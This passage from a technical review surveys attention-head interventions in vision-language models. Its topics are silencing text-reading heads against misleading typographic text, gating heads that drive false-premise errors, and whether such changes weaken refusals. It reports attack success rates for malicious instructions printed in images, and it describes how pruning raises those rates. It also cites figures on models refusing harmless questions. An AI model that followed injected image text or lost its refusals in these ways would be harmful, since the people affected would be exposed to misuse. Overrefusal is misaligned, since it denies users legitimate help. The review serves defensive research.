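Qwen's answers change less often than Gemma's, and more consistently for the better. With gating, Qwen's reported p-value for the three attacked sets together is below 10⁻¹³, which implies that fewer than 400 answers changed and more than two thirds of the changes were improvements. Gemma's p-value of 0.000076 implies nearly 700 changes, of which about 58% were improvements. Combining the three sets exaggerates the certainty somewhat, because RIO-Bench puts different words on the same photographs, so the answers aren't fully independent. Qwen's result is strong enough to hold despite this, but Gemma's is less secure, especially since its gains shrank when the evaluation was repeated.

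### Why does nothing change in InternVL3.5?

InternVL3.5 8B stayed within three correct answers of its original score on every set of questions, with or without gating. The gate did silence some heads, averaging about 1.8 of the nine selected per image, or 20%. If the heads' activity were normally distributed, it would exceed such a low threshold on about 40% of clean images. The true distribution may be skewed, but the 20% rate gives little reason to think that the selected heads respond strongly to the misleading words.

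Liu and colleagues suggest that InternVL has no localised circuit for text, meaning no small group of heads that handles most of it. Their evidence is that training the dictionaries twice led to different selections of heads. They measured the overlap as the number of heads selected both times divided by the number selected at least once. The overlap was 1 in the shallowest of the selected layers, meaning the selections were identical, but only 0.25 in the deepest. For Gemma and Qwen, the selections differed by at most one head on any set of questions.

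This explains why the heads chosen in the deepest layer might be the wrong ones, but not why silencing the heads chosen in the shallowest layer, where the selection was stable, also did nothing. The dictionaries also found features in InternVL that clearly respond to lettering, including one that responds to typewriter keys, computer keyboards, engraved bottles and stamped metal. So some heads in this encoder seem to carry information about text, but the model may not depend on them. Other heads could carry the same information, or the language model could read the letters directly from the patch tokens.

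A second explanation, that InternVL is more robust to begin with and so has less to gain, doesn't fit all the results. InternVL is more robust than Gemma, but Qwen3-VL 8B is more robust than InternVL3.5 8B on all three attacked sets and still improves. InternVL3.5 8B also has plenty of room to improve, since misleading text makes it lose 997 correct answers on the easy questions and 1,433 on the hard ones. The 4-billion-parameter version answers only 36.1% of the hard questions correctly, the lowest score of any model compared, and silencing heads didn't help it either.

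Liu and colleagues also mention the design of InternVL's adapter, the small network that connects the vision encoder to the language model. They don't test its effect, which would be hard to isolate by comparing these three models because their encoders also differ. A cleaner experiment would connect the same encoder to a language model in two ways and silence the same heads in both.

### Independent evidence from inside the language model

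No other group appears to have repeated the RIO-Bench tests with silenced encoder heads. The closest independent work is by Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, who looked for the point at which text from an image becomes available to the language model. They used photographs with text in them and made copies in which an image-editing model had painted over the text. At each layer of the language model, they calculated how the activations differed between the two versions:

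Δh = h(original) − h(text removed)

The main directions of variation in these differences, p₁, p₂ and so on, should represent what changes when text is present. Steinberg and Gal then removed the first N directions from the residual stream h:

h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · pᵢ) pᵢ

The table shows how this changed performance, in percentage points, on reading and on three tests that don't require it.

| Model | Layers of the language model | Directions removed | Reading | Counting | Spatial reasoning | General questions |
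|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 17–19 | 5 | −56.2 | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 2 | 1 | −68.0 | −9.7 | −44.2 | −22.0 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 19–22 | 5 | −73.2 | −0.5 | −3.7 | +1.0 |

Steinberg and Gal compare the first two rows and argue that Qwen processes text separately from other visual information, while InternVL mixes the two. They attribute this difference to the adapters. Qwen3-VL takes features from three depths of its vision encoder and feeds them into the first three layers of the language model, which they think lets it process text later. InternVL3.5 supplies all its visual tokens at once, before the first layer. This would support the idea that silencing heads fails in InternVL because of the adapter's design.

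The third row doesn't fit that account as well. Removing five directions from later layers of InternVL impaired reading even more than the change in layer 2 did, with hardly any loss on the other tests. Steinberg and Gal use these later layers as a control and don't discuss why reading fell so far. If the figure is right, InternVL's language model does separate text from other information, but at a later stage. Some of their other figures also need checking. For one intervention on layer 17 of Qwen3-VL 4B, one table shows counting improving by 2.7 points and another shows it falling by 0.4.

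They also silenced attention heads in the language model of Qwen3-VL 4B. They ranked its 720 heads by how much more they attended to text than to the background, and zeroed the top 93. Reading accuracy fell by 8.2 points and counting accuracy rose by 5.0. Zeroing 93 random heads instead lowered reading accuracy by 2.1 points and counting accuracy by 6.8, averaged over ten draws. So the choice of heads matters here, unlike in Gemma's encoder on the easy and medium questions. But silencing 13% of the heads reduced reading accuracy much less than removing a few directions did, so most of the information about text must reach the answer without passing through those heads.

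Silencing heads like these could affect more than reading. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* found that, in four vision-language models, the heads responsible for reading also carry information about parts of the image that contain no text.

Steinberg and Gal measured how well the models read ordinary text, not whether they resist misleading text, so their results only suggest where a defence might work. They also found that the best layers differ between models, and even between sizes of the same model. The effectiveness of attacks also varies. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), malicious instructions were about five times as effective against GPT-4o when typed as when shown in an image, and about twice as effective against Claude, while Qwen3-VL and Mistral were about equally vulnerable to both. The researchers therefore warn that a defence that works for one model may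 fail for another.

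## Can head interventions help when the prompt contradicts the image?

Silencing certain heads in the language model makes LVLMs less likely to follow a false claim in the prompt. In a study of five models, this reduced the share of answers that followed the claim by 5 to 26 percentage points. Shifting the heads' attention towards the image can also work. But both methods rely on the image being right, and silencing the wrong heads makes the problem worse.

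### A question about a dog that isn't there

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a cat on a sofa and asks, "What colour is the dog's collar?" A good answer would point out that the picture shows no dog. A model that answers "red" has followed the question's false premise.

Like the claim about the goose on the sofa, this premise doesn't pass through the vision encoder or its text-reading heads. The language model is the first component to process the word "dog" together with the image's patch tokens, so it contains the relevant heads.

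It is harder to separate useful from misleading text in the language model. Suppose the prompt asks what colour the dog is, but the image shows a cat. When the model begins its answer, a head can attend both to the patches showing the cat and to the word "dog". We can cover up a note in a photograph, but we can't remove the question, because it specifies what the model should answer. An intervention has to weaken the assumption that there is a dog while keeping the request for a colour.

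### Finding the heads that drive the error

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such heads in five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It used MMMC, a benchmark of questions with false premises about objects, attributes and relations. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) introduced MMMC, along with remedies based on prompting and training. Each misleading question has a neutral counterpart about the same image. For the cat on the sofa, the neutral question might be "What animal is in the picture?"

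The first step is to measure how strongly a model favours the false answer over the true one:

L = log p(false answer) − log p(true answer)

Jiang and colleagues then ran each model on both questions and saved every head's output for the neutral one. To test a head, they ran the misleading question again with the saved output in place of the head's own, a technique known as path patching. The head's importance is the average change over 256 examples:

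I = mean of (L before patching − L after patching)

Suppose the model gives the false answer a probability of 0.6 and the true answer 0.2, so L = log 3, or about 1.10. If patching a head makes the two answers equally likely, L falls to 0 and the head scores 1.10. It is a hallucination-driving head because its original output made the false answer more likely relative to the true one. If patching another head raises L to 1.50, that head scores −0.40 and is a hallucination-resisting head, since its original output was reducing L.

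Both kinds of head are mostly in the middle and deep layers. In all five models, the driving heads had more total influence, but the resisting influence was concentrated in fewer heads. On average, the driving scores added up to 1.51 times the resisting scores. The top five resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of the resisting total, while the top five driving heads accounted for 14.0% of the driving total.

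If we set the resisting heads' total at 100, the driving heads' total is 151. On this scale, the top five resisting heads contribute about 27 and the top five driving heads about 21, though the comparison is rough because these are averages over different models. The strongest resisting heads are therefore at least as influential as the strongest driving heads, but there are many more driving heads beyond the top five. An intervention has to silence dozens of driving heads to have much effect, and removing a handful of resisting heads by mistake could cancel that effect.

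### Silencing whole groups of heads

Patching tests one head at a time on single-word answers, so Jiang and colleagues also zeroed groups of heads while the models wrote full answers to 500 new questions. All five models followed false premises less often when the driving heads were zeroed, and more often when the resisting heads were. Zeroing 30 of each together often returned the rate of following false premises to its original level or higher, which is consistent with the strength of the top resisting heads.

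Silencing the same number of random heads had little effect, averaged over five draws. This result is clearer than the one for Gemma 3's vision encoder, where random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones on two of three test sets. But the random heads came from the whole language model, while the driving heads are mostly in its middle and deep layers. Drawing random heads from those same layers would have been a stricter test.

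Jiang and colleagues chose the driving heads using false premises about objects, but silencing them also helped with false premises about attributes and relations. A false attribute premise might be a question about "the red car" when the car is blue. The share of answers that followed the premise fell by 3.2 to 32.4 points on attribute and relation questions, and by 4.2 to 18.7 points on a separate benchmark, SCI-SemanticConflict. The heads therefore seem to contribute to a general tendency to follow the prompt. Other parts of the model must contribute too, because with these heads silenced, LLaVA-7B still followed the false premise in 95.0% of its answers on SCI-SemanticConflict.

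### Silencing heads only when there is a conflict

Silencing more driving heads also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose MACI (Modality-conflict-Aware Causal Intervention), a form of gating that works as follows:

1. Run the model on the image and the prompt, up to the point where it would begin its answer.
2. Average the outputs of the 40 strongest resisting heads at the last token of the prompt, giving a vector h.
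3. Compute the probability of a conflict, p = σ(w · h + b), where σ is the logistic function and w and b come from training on labelled examples.
4. If p is at or above a threshold, zero the driving heads (30 in the two Qwen models and up to 64 in the others). Otherwise, leave the model alone.

The detector uses the resisting heads because MACI never silences them. It gave a random misleading question a higher score than a random ordinary one 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. For false premises about attributes, which were not in its training data, the range was 77% to 89%.

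The table shows results for false premises about objects. The first three numeric columns give the share of answers that followed the premise, and the last two give accuracy on ordinary questions.

| Model | No intervention | Driving heads always silenced | MACI | Ordinary questions, no intervention | Ordinary questions, MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 78.2% | 77.7% |
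| Qwen3-VL 8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 71.9% | 70.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 46.8% | 73.5% | 68.8% |
| LLaVA 7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% | 56.9% |

MACI keeps between 75% and 93% of the reduction in premise-following that constant silencing achieves. It reduced premise-following more than the four other inference-time methods tested, including contrastive decoding. On the separate benchmark, the average reduction was 7.9 points. Jiang and colleagues don't report accuracy on ordinary questions with the heads always off, so we can't tell how much accuracy the gate preserves.

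The two Qwen models lose almost nothing on ordinary questions, but they also gain the least. InternVL3 and LLaVA gain more but lose 4.7 and 6.5 points on those questions, respectively. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the detector sometimes fires on ordinary questions, or that the driving heads in these models also have other functions.

The size of the loss on ordinary questions depends on which language model judges the answers. The figures in the table are based on DeepSeek-V3.2's judgments. When Llama-3.3-70B judged the answers instead, LLaVA lost only about 1.5 points, but LLaVA-NeXT lost 3.0 and Qwen3-VL lost 2.2. Premise-following still fell in every model tested, by 2.9 to 24.5 points, so the benefit is more certain than the loss.

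An answer can reject the prompt's false premise and still be wrong, for example by misidentifying the animal as a rabbit. With MACI, the judge's average rating of answer quality fell slightly in four models and stayed the same in Qwen3-VL. MACI makes the models less likely to accept a false premise, but it doesn't seem to improve their answers overall.

### Shifting attention instead of removing heads

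Silencing a head blocks the information it carries from the image as well as from the prompt. *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) instead keeps the heads active and changes where they attend. It studies questions that come with a passage of text. In one example, the picture shows a soccer player running, while the passage describes him standing with a clipboard. The user decides in advance whether the model should rely on the picture or the passage.

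To choose the heads, Pan and colleagues run the model with both sources, with the image alone and with the passage alone. They measure its preference under conflict as

Δ = log p(answer from the image) − log p(answer from the passage)

For each head, Pan and colleagues insert its output from the image-only run and record how much Δ rises. They then insert its output from the passage-only run and record how much Δ falls. The head's score on each example is the smaller of the two changes, with a change in the wrong direction counted as zero. If Δ rises by 0.8 and falls by 0.3, the score is 0.3. The head's overall score is the average over the examples, and it is high only if the head can move the answer either way. They call the 30 highest-scoring heads arbitration heads, and they need only ten examples to find them among more than a thousand heads.

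They then add an offset to the attention scores of these heads before the softmax turns the scores into weights. For a token i attending to a token j, the new score is

s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + αc if j belongs to the trusted source

s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − αc if j belongs to the competing source

where c is the head's importance relative to the top head, and α sets the overall strength. The softmax uses exponentials, so the offset multiplies the ratio of trusted to competing weight by exp(2αc).

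If a head puts 0.2 of its attention on the image, 0.6 on the passage and 0.2 on other tokens, setting αc = 1 changes these weights to about 0.56, 0.23 and 0.21. The head then passes on information mainly from the image, but still some from the passage. Zero ablation would have removed the head's contribution from both.

At the default setting of α = 30, however, the selected heads retain little information from the passage. For the top head, the ratio changes by a factor of about exp(60), or 10²⁶. For a head with a tenth of its importance, the ratio still changes by a factor of 400. The model keeps its access to both sources mainly because the offset leaves all the other heads unchanged. In practice, the method differs from pruning in that the selected heads still deliver information from the trusted source.

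*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) describes a method that can suppress the text part of a head's output while keeping the image part. The output can be split this way because it is a weighted sum over tokens. The method suppresses the text part only when the two parts push the answer in opposite directions, so it does nothing if both favour the same wrong answer.

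### How well does the offset work?

Pan and colleagues tested the offset on MC², a benchmark of 2,000 conflicts between an image and a passage. The table shows how often four models gave the answer supported by the image.

| Model | No intervention | Prompt says to use the image | Attention shifted to the image | Image alone, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 47.3% | 61.1% | 79.5% | 85.4% |
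| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32.7% | 48.8% | 59.8% | 84.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 33.5% | 38.8% | 61.0% | 86.8% |
| InternVL3 8B | 30.1% | 41.9% | 51.7% | 82.5% |

The offset works better than a written instruction in every model. It also works in reverse. Shifting attention to the passage raised the rate at which the models gave the passage's answer from 42.2–56.8% to 80.6–86.8%.

But if the user already knows that the image is right, deleting the passage works even better than the offset. The gap is 5.9 points for Qwen3-VL and between 25 and 31 points for the other three models. Some of that gap may be damage from the offset itself, since the share of answers that matched neither source roughly doubled in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, from about 12% or 13% to 24%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that using one source alone is a strong alternative in their tests.

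Using both the image and the passage helps when they agree. Qwen3-VL answered 94.5% of questions correctly with the image and a matching passage, compared with 85.4% with the image alone. Pan and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive version, which sets α by how much the model's image-only and passage-only predictions differ. This version kept most of the benefit of matching passages and still helped when the passage contradicted the image. Its conflict detector correctly classified 83% of conflicts and 74% of matching pairs, measured on the same examples used to set its threshold. It also requires two extra runs of the model for each question.

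The tests with other heads, all on Qwen3-VL, are also relevant to Jiang and colleagues' control. Shifting attention in 30 random heads from anywhere in the language model left the share of image answers almost unchanged at 47.5%. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the arbitration heads raised it to 54.8%, so a control that ignores layers can make the choice of heads look more important than it is. The arbitration heads still did far better, at 79.5%. Shifting attention in all of the model's heads, more than a thousand, gave 77.1%, so choosing heads matters mostly for keeping the intervention small.

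In all these tests, the misleading text is in a passage separate from the question. The question about the dog's collar contains the false premise itself, so turning down the question's tokens would weaken the request along with the premise. Turning up only the image tokens might avoid this. That worked nearly as well as the full method on MC² (79.3% against 79.5%), but nobody has reported testing it on false premises of this kind.

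### When the image is the misleading source

Shifting attention to the image lowers accuracy when the image is misleading. Pan and colleagues also used CorrelationQA, a benchmark in which the text supports the right answer and the image suggests a wrong one. In one example, the text describes an African mammal with a long neck and a spotted coat, but the picture shows a zebra. Shifting attention to the image lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 51.2% to 9.9%, while shifting it to the text raised accuracy from 51.2% to 58.9%.

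A model that ignores the prompt in favour of the image may also put more trust in misleading text within the image, such as a word on a sticky note. Some of the misleading images in CorrelationQA consist of printed words. MACI also assumes that the image is correct, and Jiang and colleagues leave misleading images to future work. An operator who used either method would need another way to handle typographic attacks.

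### Is the problem too much attention to text?

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, found evidence against an explanation that these interventions might suggest, that LVLMs attend too much to text and too little to images. They studied the yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions whatever the image shows. A model with this bias would say yes if asked whether the dog on the sofa is wearing a collar, even if the image shows no collar.

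In many LVLMs, a large share of attention goes to system tokens, which come before the image and include a start marker and general instructions. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work that often puts this share above 70%. They moved attention between system, image and question tokens in the last eight of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B's language model. They use "text" to mean only the user's question.

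They divided the system tokens' attention between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had. For example, if the system tokens have 0.7, the image 0.1 and the question 0.2, the image ends up with 0.33 and the question with 0.67. They also tried moving all of the system tokens' attention to the image, or all of it to the question. The table gives results on HallusionBench, a set of 951 questions about illusions, charts and other images. The right answer is "yes" for 42.2% of the questions.

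| Change to attention | Accuracy | Answers that were "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 89.8% |
| System attention removed, not reassigned | 45.7% | 89.3% |
| Moved from question to image | 47.2% | 83.4% |
| Moved from system to image | 51.5% | 65.8% |
| Moved from system to both | 53.3% | 59.6% |
| Moved from system to question | 58.0% | 39.1% |

Moving attention from the question to the image, the fix implied by the simple account, raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, while moving it from the system tokens to the question raised accuracy by 12.4. Four other benchmarks showed the same order, although on one of them, BEAF, the two targets worked almost equally well. Attending to a question is evidently different from accepting its premise. A model may even need to attend closely to the word "dog" to check whether the image contains one.

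Part of the gain on HallusionBench comes from LLaVA saying "yes" less often. A model that answered at random, but said "yes" as often as LLaVA, would score 43.8% before the change and 51.7% after it. That accounts for about 8 of the 12.4 points. The rest suggests that LLaVA also became better at telling the images apart.

The benefit depends on the benchmark and the model. On MME, a benchmark that asks about landmarks, films and types of scene, moving system attention to the question lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 61.3%. Chan and colleagues think that late attention to system tokens makes the model rely more on a coarse summary, which suits such questions but hides small details. In the larger LLaVA-1.5 13B, dividing the system attention between image and question no longer helped consistently and often worsened the bias, although moving it to just one of them still helped on two benchmarks.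 In Qwen2-VL, dividing it never improved accuracy by more than 0.5%.

How much a head attends to the image may also be a poor guide to its role. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined heads that help determine whether a model answers from the image or from prior knowledge, such as an object's usual colour. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of these heads' attention on the image was, on average, 0.19 to 0.24 higher when the model answered from the image. In PaliGemma, the share hardly changed, although the heads influenced the answer just as much. PaliGemma's heads seem to work through changes in the content of the tokens they attend to, so an attention offset might do less to correct its errors than Qwen's.

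### What else do the removed heads do?

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads in PaliGemma-3B's language model only by how much they attended to image tokens, then suppressed the top-ranked heads. They used Gemma 3 12B to judge the output.

| Heads suppressed | Captions judged accurate | Answers judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
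| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Caption accuracy fell by 17 points with 20 heads suppressed, while question-answering accuracy first rose and then returned to its starting level. Testing only question answering would have made the heads seem dispensable. The rise is weak evidence of a benefit, because Shanbhag and colleagues used 100 to 200 images, so it amounts to only four to eight answers. They also found that the model more often gave answers that sounded plausible but didn't match the image. The fall in caption accuracy is probably real, given its size, but without a random-head control we can't tell whether suppressing 20 other heads would have done as much harm.

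Choosing heads by what they contribute to the output can make an intervention much more selective. In *Head Pursuit* (2025), Basile, Maiorca and colleagues started from a list of words for a concept, such as colours. The language model has an output vector for each word, and they scored each head by how much of the variation in the head's output these vectors could reproduce. They then multiplied the outputs of the top-scoring heads by −1, which is stronger than zero ablation because it subtracts what each head would have added.

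Inverting 16 heads in LLaVA-NeXT 7B removed almost all colour words from its captions. Other sets of 16 did the same for words about sentiment and quantity. In each case, the captions kept more than 80% of their original score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people. Suppression in the language model can therefore be selective, but it affects correct and incorrect words alike. In one example, the intervention shortened "a small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" to "a small dachshund wearing a sweater", although the sweater was pink. Correcting false premises would require finding heads that carry mainly the premise, which can't be done with a list of words.

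Basile and colleagues also checked for side effects by choosing heads for one image-classification task and testing the model on five others. Inverting 16 heads chosen for traffic signs left the model with 1% of its original accuracy on traffic signs and between 83% and 97% on the other tasks. Heads chosen for satellite images were much less specific. Inverting them left 64% of the original accuracy on satellite images and 61% on traffic signs, even though the two sets shared only about three heads.

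## What if a removed head also supports the refusal of harmful requests?

Silencing a head could make a model less safe if the head also helps the model refuse harmful requests. The risk seems small for typed requests, which don't pass through the text-reading heads in the vision encoder. The risk is harder to rule out for requests printed in an image, because a model that can't read a request may not recognise it as harmful. Nobody appears to have measured refusals before and after silencing text-reading heads, so the evidence is indirect.

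### Finding refusal-related heads

Refusal-related heads, or "safety heads", respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for these heads with linear probes. They trained a probe on each head's output at the last token before the model began its answer, to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. Hufe and colleagues also used linear probes to trace printed words in CLIP.

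The prompts came from MM-SafetyBench, where the typed question is usually harmless and the malicious content is in the image. When Zheng and colleagues trained the probes on a tenth of the data, the probes for more than half of the heads were over 80% accurate. Information about harm is therefore widespread in the language model. To find the heads that carry it most clearly, the researchers cut the training data to 0.1%, or about two examples. Only a few heads still had probes that were consistently over 80% accurate across 20 repetitions.

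The probes alone don't show that the model uses these heads to refuse, but removing such heads does weaken refusals. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found this for text-only models in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. Zheng and colleagues found the same for LVLMs, where removing many of these heads also damaged general ability.

Studies disagree about where refusal happens in the language model. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) found the most important heads in the earlier layers. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues instead examined single neurons in ten LVLMs. They traced the refusal of harmful text to 48 to 130 neurons per model, mostly in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers. Attention heads are therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

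### Using the heads to detect malicious prompts

Zheng and colleagues built a detector from the refusal-related heads. It joins the heads' outputs into one vector and classifies it with logistic regression before the model writes its first word. If the detector flags a prompt, the system adds a warning with an instruction to refuse. The table shows how often malicious prompts succeeded and how often the models answered harmless requests, before and after adding the detector.

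| Test set | Model | Malicious prompts that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.2% → 3.6% | 94.9% → 90.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | MiniGPT4-7B | 77.7% → 4.8% | 93.4% → 91.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Qwen-VL-Chat | 91.9% → 3.5% | 97.1% → 96.5% |
| VLGuard | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.9% → 2.6% | 97.9% → 98.9% |
| VLGuard | MiniGPT4-7B | 46.4% → 1.7% | 99.1% → 99.3% |
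| VLGuard | Qwen-VL-Chat | 56.8% → 1.2% | 97.9% → 97.8% |

The starting attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench probably exaggerate the danger. An attack counts as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the benchmark includes requests for financial and health advice that a model could answer harmlessly. But the detector does seem to generalize. After training on MM-SafetyBench alone, it classified 88.6% of VLGuard prompts correctly, about ten points below a detector trained on VLGuard itself.

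Zheng and colleagues also trained classifiers on the activity of LLaVA's vision encoder. These were 93% to 94% accurate on MM-SafetyBench, almost as good as the classifiers trained on the language model, which were 95% accurate. On VLGuard they were 50% accurate, no better than guessing. VLGuard often pairs the same harmless image with both a safe and an unsafe question, and the encoder doesn't receive the question.

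When the harm is in the image, though, the encoder supplies most of the information needed to detect it. The MM-SafetyBench images in these tests combine a generated picture with a printed phrase naming the harmful activity, and Zheng and colleagues don't separate their effects. If the phrase helps the model detect the harm, silencing text-reading heads could remove information the refusal-related heads use, without changing those heads directly.

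### When compressing a model makes it less safe

Pruning a model to make it smaller can reduce its safety more than its usefulness. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) removed half of the language model's weights in six LVLMs, choosing those least important for ordinary tasks. They then tried to recover the lost safety by restoring a few of the deleted weights. Their method ranks attention heads by their importance for refusals and, within the top heads, restores weights that matter for safety and are also somewhat useful for ordinary tasks.

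In the table, attack success is the average share of unsafe responses on two safety benchmarks. Usefulness is the average score on a general benchmark and a document-reading benchmark.

| Model | Attack success: original | Pruned | Partly restored | Usefulness: original → pruned | Lost safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 90.8 → 88.6 | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 85.9 → 76.1 | 35% |
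| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 70.2 → 65.2 | 104% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 71.1 → 65.0 | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama 3) | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 75.9 → 70.7 | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 76.4 → 67.4 | 17% |

Qwen2.5-VL is the clearest case of a model losing safety while staying useful. The success rate of attacks on it rose by 12.6 points, while its usefulness fell by only 2.2. The other five models lost between 5 and 10 points of usefulness, so their lower safety may partly reflect general damage. The choice of weights also matters, since two other pruning methods removed the same share of Qwen2.5-VL's weights but raised attack success only to 3.1% and 6.4%.

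The last column of the table gives the share of lost safety that the method recovered:

recovered share = (pruned − restored) / (pruned − original)

For Qwen2.5-VL, the recovered share is (14.47 − 11.02) / (14.47 − 1.88), or 27%. The method restored only about 2 to 180 of every million deleted weights, depending on the model. The 104% for LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral is imprecise. Pruning had made only about 28 more of the 968 test responses unsafe, so a single response changes the recovered share by three or four percentage points.

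Silencing a few text-reading heads in an LVLM's vision encoder leaves the language model's weights intact. Li, Yi and colleagues didn't alter the encoder, so their results don't indicate how much safety an LVLM would lose from this change. But they show that a model can score well on ordinary tasks despite a loss of safety, so refusals need a separate test.

### When patch tokens disappear

Visual-token pruning is a closer comparison in one respect, because it changes the image information that reaches the language model. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested eight such methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*. Attacks on the unpruned model succeeded 54.0% of the time on average across three benchmarks. Six of the methods, which keep only the quarter of the tokens they rate most important, raised that rate to 59.8–63.2%, while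 usefulness fell by at most 3.4 points.

Discarding tokens at random left attack success at 52.7%, so having fewer tokens doesn't by itself make the model less safe. Two methods that compress the whole image into a few tokens lowered attack success to 46.8% and 32.0%.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the harmful methods mostly discard background. Attention weights must add up to 1, so the remaining tokens receive more attention, including those that show something harmful. Suppose S is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores of the harmful tokens, and N is the same sum for the harmless ones. The harmful tokens then receive this share of the attention:

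ρ = S / (S + N)

The share, S / (S + N), is 20% when S = 2 and N = 8, and rises to 50% if pruning reduces N to 2. In a direct test on MM-SafetyBench, removing the background raised the attack success rate from 59.4% to 65.9%, while removing the foreground lowered it to 50.0%.

They also propose a remedy that restores some discarded tokens and shifts attention towards them. With five pruning methods, it reduced the average attack success rate to between 44.8% and 50.2%. These rates are lower than the unpruned model's, so the remedy does more than undo the damage from pruning.

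Zeroing heads in the encoder doesn't discard any tokens, so it shouldn't concentrate the language model's attention in this way. The foreground result is more relevant. Removing harmful content from the image made attacks less successful, and zeroing text-reading heads could have the same effect by preventing the model from reading harmful instructions.

### Why interference is possible but uncertain

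Silencing text-reading heads will probably interfere little with refusal, mainly because those heads are in the encoder and refusal-related heads are in the language model, so the refusal-related heads themselves stay unchanged. Silencing the text-reading heads also barely affects how LVLMs respond to misleading text, which suggests that most printed text still gets through. But the heads that Jiang and colleagues silence to counter false premises are in the language model, so some of them could also be refusal-related.

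The main reason for concern is that LVLMs refuse harmful text more often than harmful pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues put the harmful content of 472 requests into images and paired each image with a neutral typed prompt asking for the steps of the activity shown. All ten models refused more often when the image contained the request as text than when it showed a harmful picture. The gap averaged 22 points, ranging from 5.9 for Qwen3-VL 8B to 51.3 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

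Li, Zhang and colleagues think this happens because reading the text activates the same refusal mechanism as a typed request. If so, a model that reads less well might also refuse less often. But text can state a harmful aim more clearly than a picture, which could explain part of the gap. They didn't examine the vision encoder, so their results don't show whether its text-reading heads affect refusal.

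A model can't follow a harmful request it can't read, but removing a head could be dangerous if the model can still read enough to follow the request and not enough to recognise the harm. It could also be dangerous if the model can no longer read text that shows why a harmless-looking request is dangerous. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of clear liquid in a bottle labelled "methanol" and asks for a cocktail recipe that uses it. A model that can read the label should refuse and warn the user, but one that can't might suggest a recipe.

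Silencing text-reading heads could also prevent some unnecessary refusals. When Li, Zhang and colleagues paired a harmless question with an unrelated image containing harmful text, the models refused 11% to 60% of the time. Without an image, they refused at most about 6% of the time.

Even harmful requests typed as text need testing, because changes to how the model represents the image can affect refusals. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) found that changing only the vision encoder weakened refusals of harmful typed requests paired with harmless images, although that change was much larger than silencing a few heads. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that adding a blank image raised attack success on Pixtral-12B from 48% to 81%. The blank image lowered attack success on three other models and had no clear effect on several more.

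### A test that would settle the question

Qwen3-VL 8B would be a good model for a direct test, because silencing its text-reading heads gave the clearest gains. Researchers would choose the heads using ordinary images with misleading text, then give the model harmful requests in three forms:

- typed, with a harmless image;
- printed in an image, with a neutral typed prompt;
- typed in harmless-looking words, with text in the image that reveals the danger.

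Each harmful request would need a harmless counterpart in the same format so that the researchers could measure unnecessary refusals and any loss of reading ability. They would test the original model, the model with the chosen heads silenced, and several versions that silence the same number of random heads in the same layers. They would use the same images for every version, since even a blank image can change the result.

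The researchers would need to count refusals, harmful answers and harmless failures separately. A model that answers "I can't read the text" has stopped refusing, but it hasn't done anything harmful.

If silencing the heads changed whether the answer was harmful for 10% of the 472 requests in each form, the 95% confidence interval for the net change would extend about three percentage points either side of the estimate. That would be precise enough to detect a moderate loss of safety. To conclude that there was no important loss, the researchers would have to decide in advance how large an increase in harmful answers they would accept, and show that the whole interval was below that limit.

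If silencing the chosen heads led to more harmful answers than silencing random ones, that would be good evidence that the text-reading heads support refusal. If refusals of printed requests fell but harmful answers didn't increase, the model would probably just be unable to read the requests.

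## Do other defences do better, and what if the attacker adapts?

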